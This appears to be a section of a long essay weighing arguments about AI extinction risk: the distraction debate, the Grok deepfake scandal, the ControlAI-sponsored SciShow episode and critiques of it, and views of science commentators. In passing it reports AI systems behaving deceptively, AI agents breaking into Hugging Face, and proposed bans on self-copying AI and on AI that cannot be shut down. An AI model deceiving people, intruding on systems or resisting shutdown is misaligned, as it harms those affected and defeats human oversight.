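A skeptic can accept these experiments' results and still argue that extinction talk distracts from present harms, because people's stated concern can stay constant while agendas and budgets shift. For example, a senator might rate her concern about deepfakes at nine out of ten in both January and June, but in between devote her committee's only free afternoon to superintelligence.

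Hoes and Gilardi measured how headlines affect readers. Their experiments did not vary editors' earlier decisions about which stories to run and which reporters to reassign. Legislators, unlike survey participants, have staff, lobbyists and a legislative calendar. Researchers know little about legislators' views on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) mentions only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions, a survey of 690 local officials about adopting technology such as autonomous vehicles.

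Even complete budget records would need interpretation, because the effect of extinction talk depends on what would have been spent without it. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, $8 million of it on present harms. Extinction then enters the news, and the foundation's AI spending rises to $30 million, with $12 million for present harms. Spending on present harms has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 80 percent to 40 percent. If the talk of extinction brought in the new money, work on present harms gained $4 million. If the money was coming anyway and the old proportions would have held, that work received $12 million less than it otherwise would have.

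Swoboda and colleagues examined the institutional version of the claim one premise at a time and found most of it unsupported. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches and funding for organizations in the field, held steady or grew. These facts rule out the idea that extinction talk has entirely displaced attention to present harms, but they can't show which other laws would have passed without it. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which is not a neutral party in this debate.

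In the same paper, Swoboda and colleagues concede that the two concerns can call for different work, since money spent on cleaning bias and toxicity out of training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit did emphasize existential risk, but they find that natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss. A skeptic can fairly answer that this explains why the agenda shifted but doesn't deny that it did.

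The Grok scandal helps test this claim because it came after years of prominent warnings about extinction. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) called it the biggest AI story of the year's first week. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that governments around the world were objecting by January 6. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on January 12 and called it a "highest priority", according to a comment from the University of Oxford. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10 percent by mid-January, although Grok could still make sexualized images of individuals on January 20.

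Concern about superintelligence didn't stop anyone in this story from noticing the scandal. But a scandal that large is easy to notice. A faulty license plate reader harms one driver at a time and will never be the biggest story of the week. If extinction talk does displace coverage of present harms, it probably displaces coverage of harms like this one.

### Whether anyone intends it

The accusation of deliberate diversion is older than Brown's essay. In 2023 an article in The Conversation pointed to "commercial incentives to manufacture fear". But it was describing regulatory capture, and wanting favorable rules is a different motive from wanting to draw attention away from deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company's agreements kept employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. That would be odd if the company wanted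 such warnings to distract from present harms.

ControlAI's record counts strongly against the charge. According to its *Campaign against Deepfakes*, the group began campaigning in December 2023 for a ban covering everyone who helps to make or spread deepfakes, including sexual ones. It says it won the public support of 64 British legislators and drafted bills for Britain and the United States. So the organization Brown singles out was seeking a remedy for this kind of abuse two years before Grok's images appeared, which would have been unlikely if it planned to keep the subject out of view.

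None of this refutes Brown's complaint about effects. The chief executive of a small group has less time for deepfakes if he also works on superintelligence. If ControlAI has moved staff from its deepfake campaign to its superintelligence campaign, that would be a minor example of the budget version of the claim, and its payroll would be better evidence than its interviews.

### Developer liability as a test case

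Whether the two agendas compete depends a good deal on the policy. One example is the question of who should be legally liable for an image like Grok's. X's safety team warned that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, replies that xAI's design decisions shaped the images and that its system published them automatically. In the US, Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers what a platform's own AI generates.

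In *Combatting deepfakes*, Miotti and Wasil (2024) want duties for every party in the "supply chain", which starts with a few model developers and ends with billions of potential users. An open letter made a similar demand in February 2024. Its signers included Joy Buolamwini, who has criticized the focus on existential risk, and Stuart Russell, who is known for warning about it (Brady, 2024, *Over 300 global experts urge governments to tackle deepfake threats*). Their agreement makes sense because such a law would give victims a defendant who has money and can fix the fault at its source. For people worried about extinction, it would also establish that developers must take reasonable precautions against what their models do.

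The extinction and present-harms agendas differ on which developers the law should cover. Bills aimed at catastrophe tend to target the largest models. When Newsom vetoed such a bill in California, he objected partly that smaller, specialized models could be just as disruptive. People can make sexual deepfakes with modest software, so a size threshold that suits extinction campaigners may leave victims with nobody to sue.

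They also differ in timing. Damages compensate the woman in a fake photograph and may deter other developers, but they can't remedy an extinction. Campaigners who fear extinction therefore want limits before anyone builds the system, and ControlAI wants an outright ban. A legislature can pass both kinds of rule, or trade one for the other, for example by accepting controls on future superintelligence in return for shielding today's products from lawsuits. A documented trade like this would be much stronger evidence for Brown's case than podcast interviews.

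## The dispute over SciShow's sponsored AI video

ControlAI also pays popular YouTube channels to cover extinction risk. In 2025 it sponsored "We've Lost Control of AI", a SciShow episode hosted by Hank Green. This gave skeptics a specific script to check and a payment to object to.

Before the SciShow episode, Green had discussed the subject without a sponsor on his personal channel, in an interview of about an hour with Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Carl Brown responded to the episode in *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, a video of about thirteen minutes, and then in the longer *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*, which also criticizes Kurzgesagt and the science educator Kyle Hill. The blog essay *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, 2025), published on December 3,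 repeats some of Brown's points and adds others.

The blogger thought Green was far too warm toward Soares, but noticed that Green kept turning to ordinary explanations while Soares steered him toward exotic ones. From the interview alone, the blogger would have concluded that Green hadn't done his research. The blogger is harsher about the SciShow episode, calling it "wildly irresponsible".

### Lethality, inevitability and exceptionalism

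Brown groups the science channels' claims under labels that fit the acronym "L.I.E.S." Lethality is the claim that AI will cause human extinction. Inevitability is the claim that nobody can stop or regulate its development. Exceptionalism overstates how new AI is and how much it differs from earlier technologies.

Brown spends two and a half minutes on whether AI could be lethal, the question that matters most to the dispute, and almost six on where the narratives come from. To show that more computers won't produce AGI, he cites an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and an interview in which Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says the field is moving from an age of scaling to an age of research. But Sutskever also signed a 2023 statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Someone can think the age of scaling is over and still expect research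 to produce something dangerous. The interview therefore supports Brown's claim about scaling but does little to show that the extinction theory is nonsense.

One of the videos Brown criticizes is titled "Superintelligent A.I. Will Be Unstoppable". Taken literally, the title is about a system that already exists, although it sounds like a claim that superintelligence is inevitable. A superintelligence could be unstoppable once it is running even if governments could easily have prevented a company from building it.

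Brown's main example of exceptionalism is SciShow's comparison of AI development with the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. He calls the comparison factually incorrect. According to his sources, physicists discovered the neutron in 1932 and announced nuclear fission in January 1939. The Manhattan Project began in June 1942, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, six and a half years after the fission announcement. Researchers described the first artificial neural networks in 1943, more than eighty years before SciShow's episode. By that count, AI has developed slowly compared with the bomb.

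Whether AI developed faster than the bomb depends on when one starts counting. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. Brown has shown that the comparison is debatable, but not that SciShow lied. A correction about speed should change how urgent the problem seems to a viewer, but the case for existential risk doesn't require AI to have developed faster than the bomb, since a technology that took eighty years to arrive can still be dangerous.

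### The olympiad and the bioweapons test

Brown spends less than half a minute on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had scored at gold-medal level on that year's problems, and Brown links to a report that the olympiad rebuked the company for its claims. OpenAI had arranged the grading itself. Anyone who repeats such a result should say who graded it, so Brown's correction is fair if SciShow treated the score as an official medal. But the correction does little to weaken the point about capability, because Google DeepMind reported the same score that month and the olympiad's coordinators had graded its answers.

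Brown's more important objection is to an example about alignment. Green discusses a test of whether Anthropic's Claude models could help someone make biological weapons, and Brown points out that Anthropic had disabled the models' safeguards for it. Developers do this to find out what a model knows, separately from what it would agree to tell the public. A model that answers dangerous questions after its developers have removed its refusals is doing what they asked. The test is evidence that the model has knowledge people could misuse, but not that it has goals of its own, so a viewer who took it for an example of misalignment would be mistaken.

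The test is still not reassuring, since safeguards can fail and thieves can steal a model. According to the organizers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the statement Brown thinks SciShow should have used, companies rate their newest models' potential for biological misuse as medium to high.

Brown also makes a short version of the distraction argument when he complains that SciShow's script plays down "practical and visible" problems. He links to lawsuits over the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots.

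### The two expert statements

Brown spends nearly a third of his first video on what he calls SciShow's biggest omission. SciShow's episode cites the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Brown would have preferred the Red Lines statement, which its organizers launched at the United Nations.

| | Statement on AI Risk | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
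|---|---|---|
| Date | May 30, 2023 | September 22, 2025 |
| Dangers it names | Extinction | Engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of people including children, security threats, mass unemployment, human rights violations, weakening human control |
| What signers ask for | Priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | An international agreement on enforceable limits by the end of 2026 |
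| Nobel laureates | Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who both won in 2024 | Ten at launch, by the organizers' count, including Hinton |
| Signers from AI companies | Chief executives, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hassabis | Senior staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist; none of those three chief executives among the featured names |

Brown has a good case for the longer document. It covers harms that viewers may already have experienced, and it calls for government action that could constrain a company. An executive could sign the extinction sentence without changing anything at work. As the blogger observes, the sentence contains no date, mechanism or remedy. But choosing the shorter, better-known statement is an editorial decision, and it is wrong to call it "lying".

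The fromjason.xyz essay goes further than Brown and gets several things wrong. It says the extinction statement "is not the document signed by multiple Nobel Prize winners", but Hinton and Hassabis both signed it before winning their prizes. Brown's source list for the longer video lists Hinton as a signatory of both statements but omits Hassabis. The essay also calls the Red Lines text the "original document" and says technology executives found it convenient to omit its details, but the extinction statement is more than two years older.

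Brown's list shows that the Red Lines statement drew much broader support. He names eleven Nobel recipients who signed only that statement, including the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. Three are on his list because of peace prizes that went to organizations (the chemical weapons watchdog and the UN's climate panel), but that still leaves eight.

Green's exact description of the signers is less clear. In the published essay, he credits Nobel Prize winners, but in a rough transcription in an earlier draft, fromjason.xyz's *Zebras all the way down*, he credits winners of the Nobel Peace Prize. If the draft is right, Green may have confused the two statements, because Hinton won for physics and Hassabis for chemistry, whereas peace laureates such as Maria Ressa signed the Red Lines.

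The blogger also reports that Green read the extinction sentence almost word for word but left out "extinction". If so, he misquoted it and made the signers' warning sound milder than it was. The blogger guesses that Green either wanted viewers worried enough to click on the sponsor's link but not enough to ask questions, or was embarrassed. There is no evidence for either motive. A softened quotation is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that the episode was selling an apocalypse.

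### Whether the Red Lines organizers reject extinction risk

The blogger correctly points out that the Red Lines statement never uses the word "extinction". But the essay quotes only the sentence that lists dangers. In the sentences that follow, the signers say that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, and that many experts expect it to become "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control in the coming years".

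The organizers also see problems beyond present harms. Their press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), calls recent cases of AI-driven delusion and suicide "only early glimpses of far greater dangers that lie ahead". That nearly reverses Brown's order of priorities. The organizers suggest possible red lines, including bans on AI that copies itself without permission and on AI that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. Stuart Russell, who founded one of the three organizing bodies, a Berkeley research center, said of the campaign that world powers must make sure highly capable AI is not the last event in human history.

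The signatories overlap as well. At least thirteen of the names featured on the extinction statement also appear on the Red Lines list, including Hinton, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The center also signed the Red Lines call as an organization, as did PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. An announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), advertised "top signatories from the CAIS statement". In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, which accompanied the earlier statement, Hendrycks named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks to deal with at the same time.

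None of this means that Stiglitz or Doudna expects AI to kill everyone, and the organizers warn that their explanations may not reflect every signer's views. But not signing the 2023 statement doesn't show that someone rejects the extinction claim, either. People who disagree about extinction can sign the Red Lines statement together. That is useful in a campaign for a treaty, but it also means the statement isn't evidence that experts consider the extinction theory "unsupported nonsense".

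### ControlAI's money and aims

Brown describes the episode's message as industry propaganda. According to the essay, he told viewers that ControlAI had once approached him about collaborating, and that when he looked into it, it felt to him like a propaganda arm of the AI industry. The blogger agrees with him but concedes that the group's funding is opaque.

Some of ControlAI's funding is public. ControlAI's *About Us* describes the group as a nonprofit company in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax category for advocacy groups that may lobby and generally don't have to name their donors publicly. Germany requires more disclosure from organizations that want to lobby its parliament. In the Bundestag lobby register (2026), ControlAI's Washington office declared between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations for February to December 2025, and named one large donor, Secure Future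 Research, whose gift falls in the same range. It also declared that it lobbies only on its own behalf.

That entry contains no AI company, but it doesn't show who finances Secure Future Research. It covers only one office, and its total is very unlikely to be the whole income of a group that lists nine staff members. Longterm Wiki, which is machine-written and therefore a weak source, traces ControlAI to the AI start-up Conjecture and lists no major funders. If that is right, ControlAI does have roots in an AI company, though Conjecture also signed the Red Lines statement.

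The wider movement's finances give skeptics a better argument. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that two of the movement's most influential donors, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. So some of the people who fund warnings about AI have had a stake in a company that makes it. The blogger cites both men's money in criticizing the Center for AI Safety.

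If applied consistently, the test would also count against the statement that Brown and the blogger prefer. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists grants recommended for Tallinn to fund, including $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $336,000 for The Future Society, one of the Red Lines organizers. The list does not include ControlAI.

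ControlAI's aims also count against the charge. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour say that the group must secure an international ban on developing superintelligence. They estimate that about $50 million a year would give it a concrete chance of succeeding in the next few years. It would be strange for the leading AI companies to fund this campaign, since the ban would forbid the most ambitious version of their own product.

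A skeptic can answer that such a ban would keep today's leading companies ahead. The blogger adds that ControlAI is lobbying Congress for AI licenses, which would end the open-source models that are reducing OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits. Licensing might well help those companies, but an organization can support a policy that benefits a company without taking orders from it. Political committees backed by OpenAI and Meta also attack the AI safety movement as "doomers" whose regulations would favor Anthropic. If ControlAI worked for the whole industry, OpenAI would therefore be funding both sides.

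Documents could still prove Brown right. A list of the British company's donors, or of the people behind Secure Future Research, would be far better evidence than the similarity between ControlAI's warnings and some executives' warnings.

### The complaint about sponsored persuasion

The blogger objects to the sponsorship itself, regardless of where ControlAI gets its money, writing that "the video itself is the advertisement." The blogger contrasts the episode with a reviewer who talks about iPads and then advertises a screen protector. That sponsor buys a minute next to the content, whereas ControlAI paid for an episode about its own cause. Green recommended the group at the end, and the video's description encouraged viewers to sign up for its tools for political action.

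This complaint is fair because viewers rely on a science channel to choose subjects that are interesting or well established, and they can't tell whether SciShow would have made this episode without the payment. They would have the same problem if the sponsor were a vaccination charity and every sentence in the script were correct.

SciShow did not hide the connection, since both critics knew who the sponsor was and the description linked to it. The channel had also worked with an advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, on an earlier episode, *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*. It disclosed that partnership in the episode's description and linked to the institute's article on why people can't simply switch off a dangerous AI.

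Viewers can infer little about a sponsor's influence over a script from its name alone. Rational Animations disclosed more about *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*, its film with ControlAI. It said that one of its writers had worked on the script with Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, and that ControlAI had given extensive feedback over several rounds. Neither Brown's descriptions nor the essay establishes who wrote or approved SciShow's script, so ControlAI may have shaped all of it or none of it. SciShow could settle the matter by publishing the terms of the sponsorship.

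Sponsorship can also distort the overall picture even when every creator is sincere, because sponsors choose whom to pay. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through its digital media program, whose application form mentions plans to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced creators required 60 percent of their output during the program to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean jobs as well as catastrophe. A viewer who sees several channels take up the same worry may reasonably but wrongly assume they arrived at it independently.

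In his written statement to the newspaper, Green answered the general criticism by pointing to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Senator Bernie Sanders and with Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is a reasonable defense of his work as a whole, and the unsponsored hour with Soares also suggests that ControlAI's money did not create his interest in the subject. The defense is weaker for SciShow subscribers who never visit his personal channel.

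Miotti told the newspaper that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that creators are a big part of how the public gets information. That explains why a group whose own videos had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, as of the newspaper's April report, would pay for an episode that drew 1.8 million, but it doesn't address whether the episode was independent. Neither man responded to Brown's factual corrections in the article, and the bioweapons example especially deserved an answer.

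Opponents of the safety movement also have plenty of money. Meta and OpenAI back committees, and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has started his own. He blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer does not report that any of these committees pays YouTubers to argue against extinction risk. Companies that oppose regulation may welcome a programmer calling the extinction theory nonsense, but that is no reason to suspect Brown of working for them.

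## Science commentators who say there is no intelligence to fear

Angela Collier, the physicist who made the 2023 video "AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway", objects to the name "AI", whereas SciShow's sponsored episode presented AI as something people could lose control of. *For your consideration* (2024), a page of recommended viewing at Old Dominion University, includes Collier's video with a short text that is probably the video's own description. The text calls AI tools "helpful and cool as long as you know their limitations", but also states that AI doesn't exist, that biased data will produce biased results, and that nobody should use AI to make decisions.

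### A misleading word and a warning about institutions

Collier's claim that "AI does not exist" is about vocabulary. According to *Response to Dr. Collier on AI*, she explains early in the video that AI is a research field, machine learning is part of AI, and deep learning is part of machine learning. A machine learning program gets some of its numbers from data instead of from a programmer. Most people who hear "AI" picture something closer to AGI, which did not exist in 2023, so her claim is true in that sense. But the research field does exist. It dates from the 1950s and includes programs as simple as a perfect tic-tac-toe player.

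Others share Collier's objection to the word. A YouTube script by chaiaeran, *AI Does Not Exist*, shares half her title, and the sociologist Vassilis Galanos defends the same claim in an October 2025 video, *Does AI Even Exist?* (Galanos, 2025). Bender and Hanna also called the term misleading on KQED's program. Even specialists disagree about what it covers. The Nation's *What Is Artificial Intelligence Anyway?* quotes Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who has worked on AI since the 1980s, as saying that the more people explore the subject, the harder it is to agree on a definition.

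The rest of Collier's title is about institutions. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Programs sold as AI find patterns in data and reproduce the data's faults.
2. The name leads people to credit these programs with judgment.
3. Banks, hospitals and employers will therefore let them make decisions about people.
4. Many of those decisions will be wrong, and the people affected will suffer for it.

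Collier predicts that AI programs will cause widespread damage because they are not intelligent. Her argument has little to do with warnings about extinction, which concern later systems, and her complaint about the word "AI" can't settle what companies will build next.

### A data scientist's corrections

A data scientist who works in lending wrote the response. He agrees that AGI is hypothetical and doesn't expect it soon, but says he doesn't know the future. He also admits that people in his profession use "AI" loosely, mostly for marketing.

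His main correction concerns mortgages. He writes that about 28 minutes into the video, Collier claims that banks must have a human check each application, and shows a press release from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator. He calls this "completely untrue". American lenders can let a machine make the decision, but they must explain why they turned an applicant down. Many use logistic regression, which multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results, so they can see which fact hurt the score most. Lenders are now moving to gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is much harder to explain. In the press release, the bureau warned them that a complicated model doesn't excuse them from explaining a refusal.

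Other sources support him. Ginnie Mae, a government corporation that guarantees mortgage securities, cited a forecast that most mortgage lenders would use AI for some part of their work by the end of 2021. For a 2023 FHLBank San Francisco report, researchers drew on nearly 50 interviews and found that firms mostly used AI for efficiency and that it could widen racial disparities.

Collier was wrong that the law required a human to look at every application, and the absence of that safeguard makes her larger worry more serious. The National Consumer Law Center (2024) told the Treasury that complex models nobody can explain defeat the purpose of the law against discrimination in lending. Credit scores raise a similar problem. On a Brookings podcast (2025), Aaron Klein said that his answer to people who ask whether a new credit card would raise or lower their FICO score is "I don't know and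 neither does FICO". He considers the score a "pretty dumb" form of AI.

CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* summarizes a randomized experiment, covering two million loan applications in 40 American states, in which loans approved by machine did better than loans approved by people. That weakens the case for a blanket rule against automated decisions, but it doesn't show that the refusals were fair, because a lender can do well while turning away people who would have repaid. The data scientist himself writes that, under any method, lenders could often have safely approved most of the applicants they rejected.

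He also thinks Collier blames machines for mistakes that people make too. Doctors who train mostly on photographs of white patients can miss a skin condition on darker skin, and so can a program trained on those photographs. Collier describes an algorithm that learns to recognize glass cats and then labels a glass beaker a cat, which she treats as an error only a computer would make. He replies that people also learn most categories from examples and misapply them in similar ways. His comparison is a good answer to anyone who takes such errors as proof that a machine has no intelligence, but a weaker answer to Collier's worry about harm, because a program sold to a thousand hospitals can miss the condition in all of them, while a doctor who misses it affects only their own patients.

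One of his own arguments holds up only in part. He wrote that machine learning rarely beats experts without a large supply of clear right answers, such as checkmate in chess or whether a borrower repaid. He thought ChatGPT lacked such a supply, so he didn't expect it to surpass experts, and he found it "practically useless" for his own coding and writing. The condition was sensible, but developers have since found such a supply in mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark, and have trained language models on them.

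### Hossenfelder and Tyson on AI

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist with a large YouTube channel, published "I believe chatbots understand part of what they say" on March 11, 2023. Her description of the video, reproduced in the OpenAI user forum thread *Sabine Hossenfelder*, says that she used to think AI systems were "pretty dumb" but had recently come to think they understood some of what they do, "if not very much".

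The thread also illustrates partial understanding, since ChatGPT in 2023 could state latitudes correctly but not reliably apply them. A user repeated what he described as her test, asking ChatGPT for the coordinates of London and Toronto and then which city was farther north. ChatGPT correctly gave London's latitude as 51.5 degrees and Toronto's as 43.7, but concluded that Toronto was farther north. It took several corrections to get a consistent answer.

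By July 2025 Hossenfelder was more interested in what AI would do to science. In *Sabine Hossenfelder on AI, bad physics, and why science needs reform* (Hunter, 2025), she describes giving a language model a confusing claim from a decades-old paper. The model suggested what was wrong with the claim, and she looked it up and found that the suggestion was correct. She still considered the models "not truly creative" and expected them to flood journals with recycled ideas. In the description of a video on AI coding, she says studies show less benefit than promised, "at least for now".

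Hunter writes that she "isn't an AI doomer", but the phrase is his, and he uses it to introduce her enthusiasm for AI as a research tool. In her remarks, she discusses understanding, creativity and usefulness. She doesn't say how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, so it would be a mistake to cite her remarks as a physicist's judgment of extinction risk.

Neil deGrasse Tyson, an American astrophysicist, called the excitement about AI overrated on the comedian Hasan Minhaj's YouTube podcast in 2025. Telegraph India's *ChatGPT can’t brew coffee, says Neil deGrasse Tyson* quotes him as doubting that AGI was "in the offing" or that people would value it. He thought alarming predictions got attention because calmer experts were less fun to interview. But he said that "bad actors with access to AGI" would pose real risks, and that he had no problem with guardrails.

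In September 2026 a reporter asked Tyson about whistleblowers who feared that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. According to TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026), he acknowledged a "risk of taking us all over" but said that AI would do far more good than harm. He called on world leaders and the companies' chief executives to prevent a "mutual assured destruction scenario". He had also supported guardrails in 2025, but the danger he described then came from people misusing AI, while in 2026 he granted that AI itself might take over. A street interview is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, but he clearly sees something to fear.

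Tyson's point about benefits holds only if catastrophe is very unlikely, because otherwise even a long list of benefits can't outweigh a loss that ends them all. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton makes this argument in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, where he says nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. A reader can side with Tyson if they put the risk at one in a million, but not if they accept 10 percent.

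### From "it only predicts text" to "it cannot be dangerous"

Viewers often take reassurance from a description of how language models work. They reason that a model only predicts text, so it doesn't understand anything, so it can't be dangerous.

The best-known version of the premise is the "stochastic parrot", Emily Bender's term for a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning", as Languagehat's *Linguist vs. Chatbots* quotes it. Bender and her co-authors introduced the term in a 2021 paper that criticized large models for social, environmental and financial harms. They thought the models understood nothing but were still dangerous, so their view doesn't support the inference that a system without understanding is safe.

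"Only predicts text" accurately describes the first stage of training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If the word that actually follows had probability p, the penalty is −log p, and training adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.7 for a word that was given a 50 percent probability and about 4.6 for one that was given 1 percent.

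Saying that a model "only" predicts the next word describes how developers score it, but not what it computes to score well. Suppose the text reads "347 × 29 =". A model that has memorized this product can continue with 10,063. For products it has never seen, the surest way to predict the next digits is to do the multiplication. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given model does that or relies on a cruder shortcut. In Statistical Modeling's *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent. Here’s why* (2023), Carpenter jokes that people would count as "dumb meat" if we described them in the same way. Since such a low-level description would also rule out human intelligence, it can't show that the models lack intelligence, though his comparison doesn't show that they have it.

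The description also leaves out the later training on human ratings and on problems that a computer can mark. When a program runs a model's output as commands, the model can send messages, move files and write software. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were language models with tools of this kind, which counts against the argument that text prediction is harmless.

### Understanding, consciousness and competence

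People who discuss whether AI is "really" intelligent tend to confuse consciousness, understanding and competence. A system is conscious if it feels like something to be that system. Understanding is harder to define, but usually means grasping what words refer to and how things work well enough to handle new cases. Competence is the ability to achieve a result reliably.

As Tidman (2023) explains in *The Chinese Room Experiment ... and Today’s AI Chatbots*, the philosopher John Searle proposed the Chinese room in 1980 to argue that computers manipulate symbols without knowing what they mean. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, although he can't read the language. According to TwinMind's *I believe chatbots understand part of what they say. Let me explain*, a machine-written summary, Hossenfelder discusses the argument in her 2023 video. Philosophers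 still disagree about it. But Searle assumes that the man's answers are good, so even if he is right about understanding, his argument puts no limit on what the room can do. For example, the man could write payment orders that a Chinese bank would carry out.

Chess programs are a less philosophical example of the same point. A traditional engine lists its legal moves, works out the possible replies many turns ahead, gives each resulting position a number, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best play. This procedure requires no experience and no grasp of what a king or a war is. The best engines beat every human alive even though they only compare numbers.

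A skeptic can fairly ask why people worry about language models when nobody worries about chess programs. A chess engine is safe because it is competent at only one game and can move only the pieces on a board, not because it lacks understanding. The danger from any system depends on what it can do, what it has access to and what its training or instructions lead it to pursue. A skeptic could therefore argue that language models will stay incompetent at the things that matter, or that people will keep them away from anything important. Evidence could support either claim. A lack of understanding supports them only if understanding is necessary for some dangerous ability, such as carrying out a long plan in unfamiliar conditions. It might be, but a skeptic would have to argue that separately.

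The same distinction applies to claims that AI is conscious. IFLScience's *Can AI Be Conscious?* (2026) reasonably advises readers to take them "with a mountain of salt", but none of the four claims in the case for existential risk requires AI to be conscious.

A skeptic can also accept that AI is intelligent. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like AGI may already exist. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview by Mounk, he still compares extinction by AI to an alien landing, calling it a made-up risk that comes mainly from science fiction. The comparison is weak, because people are spending billions of dollars to develop AI and nobody is working to bring about an alien landing. But Kaplan at least disputes the danger itself, so better test scores wouldn't refute him the way they would refute a skeptic whose case depends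 on AI being unintelligent.

### When expertise in physics helps

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk skeptical of AI doom, describes how physicists settled an earlier question about human extinction. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so the physicists had to work out whether the reaction would sustain itself, and they concluded that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust this answer because nuclear reactions follow fairly simple laws, which they understood well.

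AI has no comparable theory. Nobody can calculate from a model's design whether it will deceive its users. In 2023 Carpenter described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew, and said nobody knew why or where this would happen. A physicist's training in estimation and statistics is useful here, but it doesn't replace such a theory.

The German theoretical physicist Tobias Osborne argued in January 2026 that stories of runaway superintelligence fail once one accounts for energy use and heat, as 王 reports in the Chinese-language news article *學者批：AI毀滅人類是假議題*. He is right that no machine can improve itself forever on a finite supply of power, but the limit may be far above human ability. To rule out superintelligence, he would need to show that the limit is close to human ability, and the brain's low energy use suggests that it isn't. Physics allows human intelligence on about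 20 watts, and a one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains. Today's chips are much less efficient than brains at many tasks, though, which may slow progress.

Physicists are also well placed to judge whether AI can do physics. *Microdosing Vibe Physics*, an August 2025 post on the physics blog 4gravitons, called it implausible that people could do theoretical physics by chatting with a model. A 2026 post on the same blog describes an AI system that made "a significant next step" in a research program for about $1,000, but cautions that this reveals little about whether AI can make field-defining discoveries. The result does not refute Hossenfelder's doubts about AI's creativity, but her 2025 remark that real progress is "not so easy" with these tools now needs qualifying.

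Expertise in physics doesn't guarantee familiarity with AI. Sarah Demers, who chairs Yale's physics department and is helping to write a policy statement on AI in physics, had never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude, according to Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). She may not need to, since policy for a scientific field depends on much besides the tools, but a YouTuber who tells viewers what the systems can't do has less excuse for not having tried them.

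The science writer Philip Ball, by contrast, distrusts experts who work in the AI industry. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he complains that journalists accepted the warnings from Anthropic's employees because "these are the people making the technology". According to the summary of a second article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and most of their predictions have been wrong. Failed predictions are a good reason to discount someone's next one, but Ball would have to apply that test to the skeptics too, including the data scientist who in 2023 expected ChatGPT to stay below expert level.

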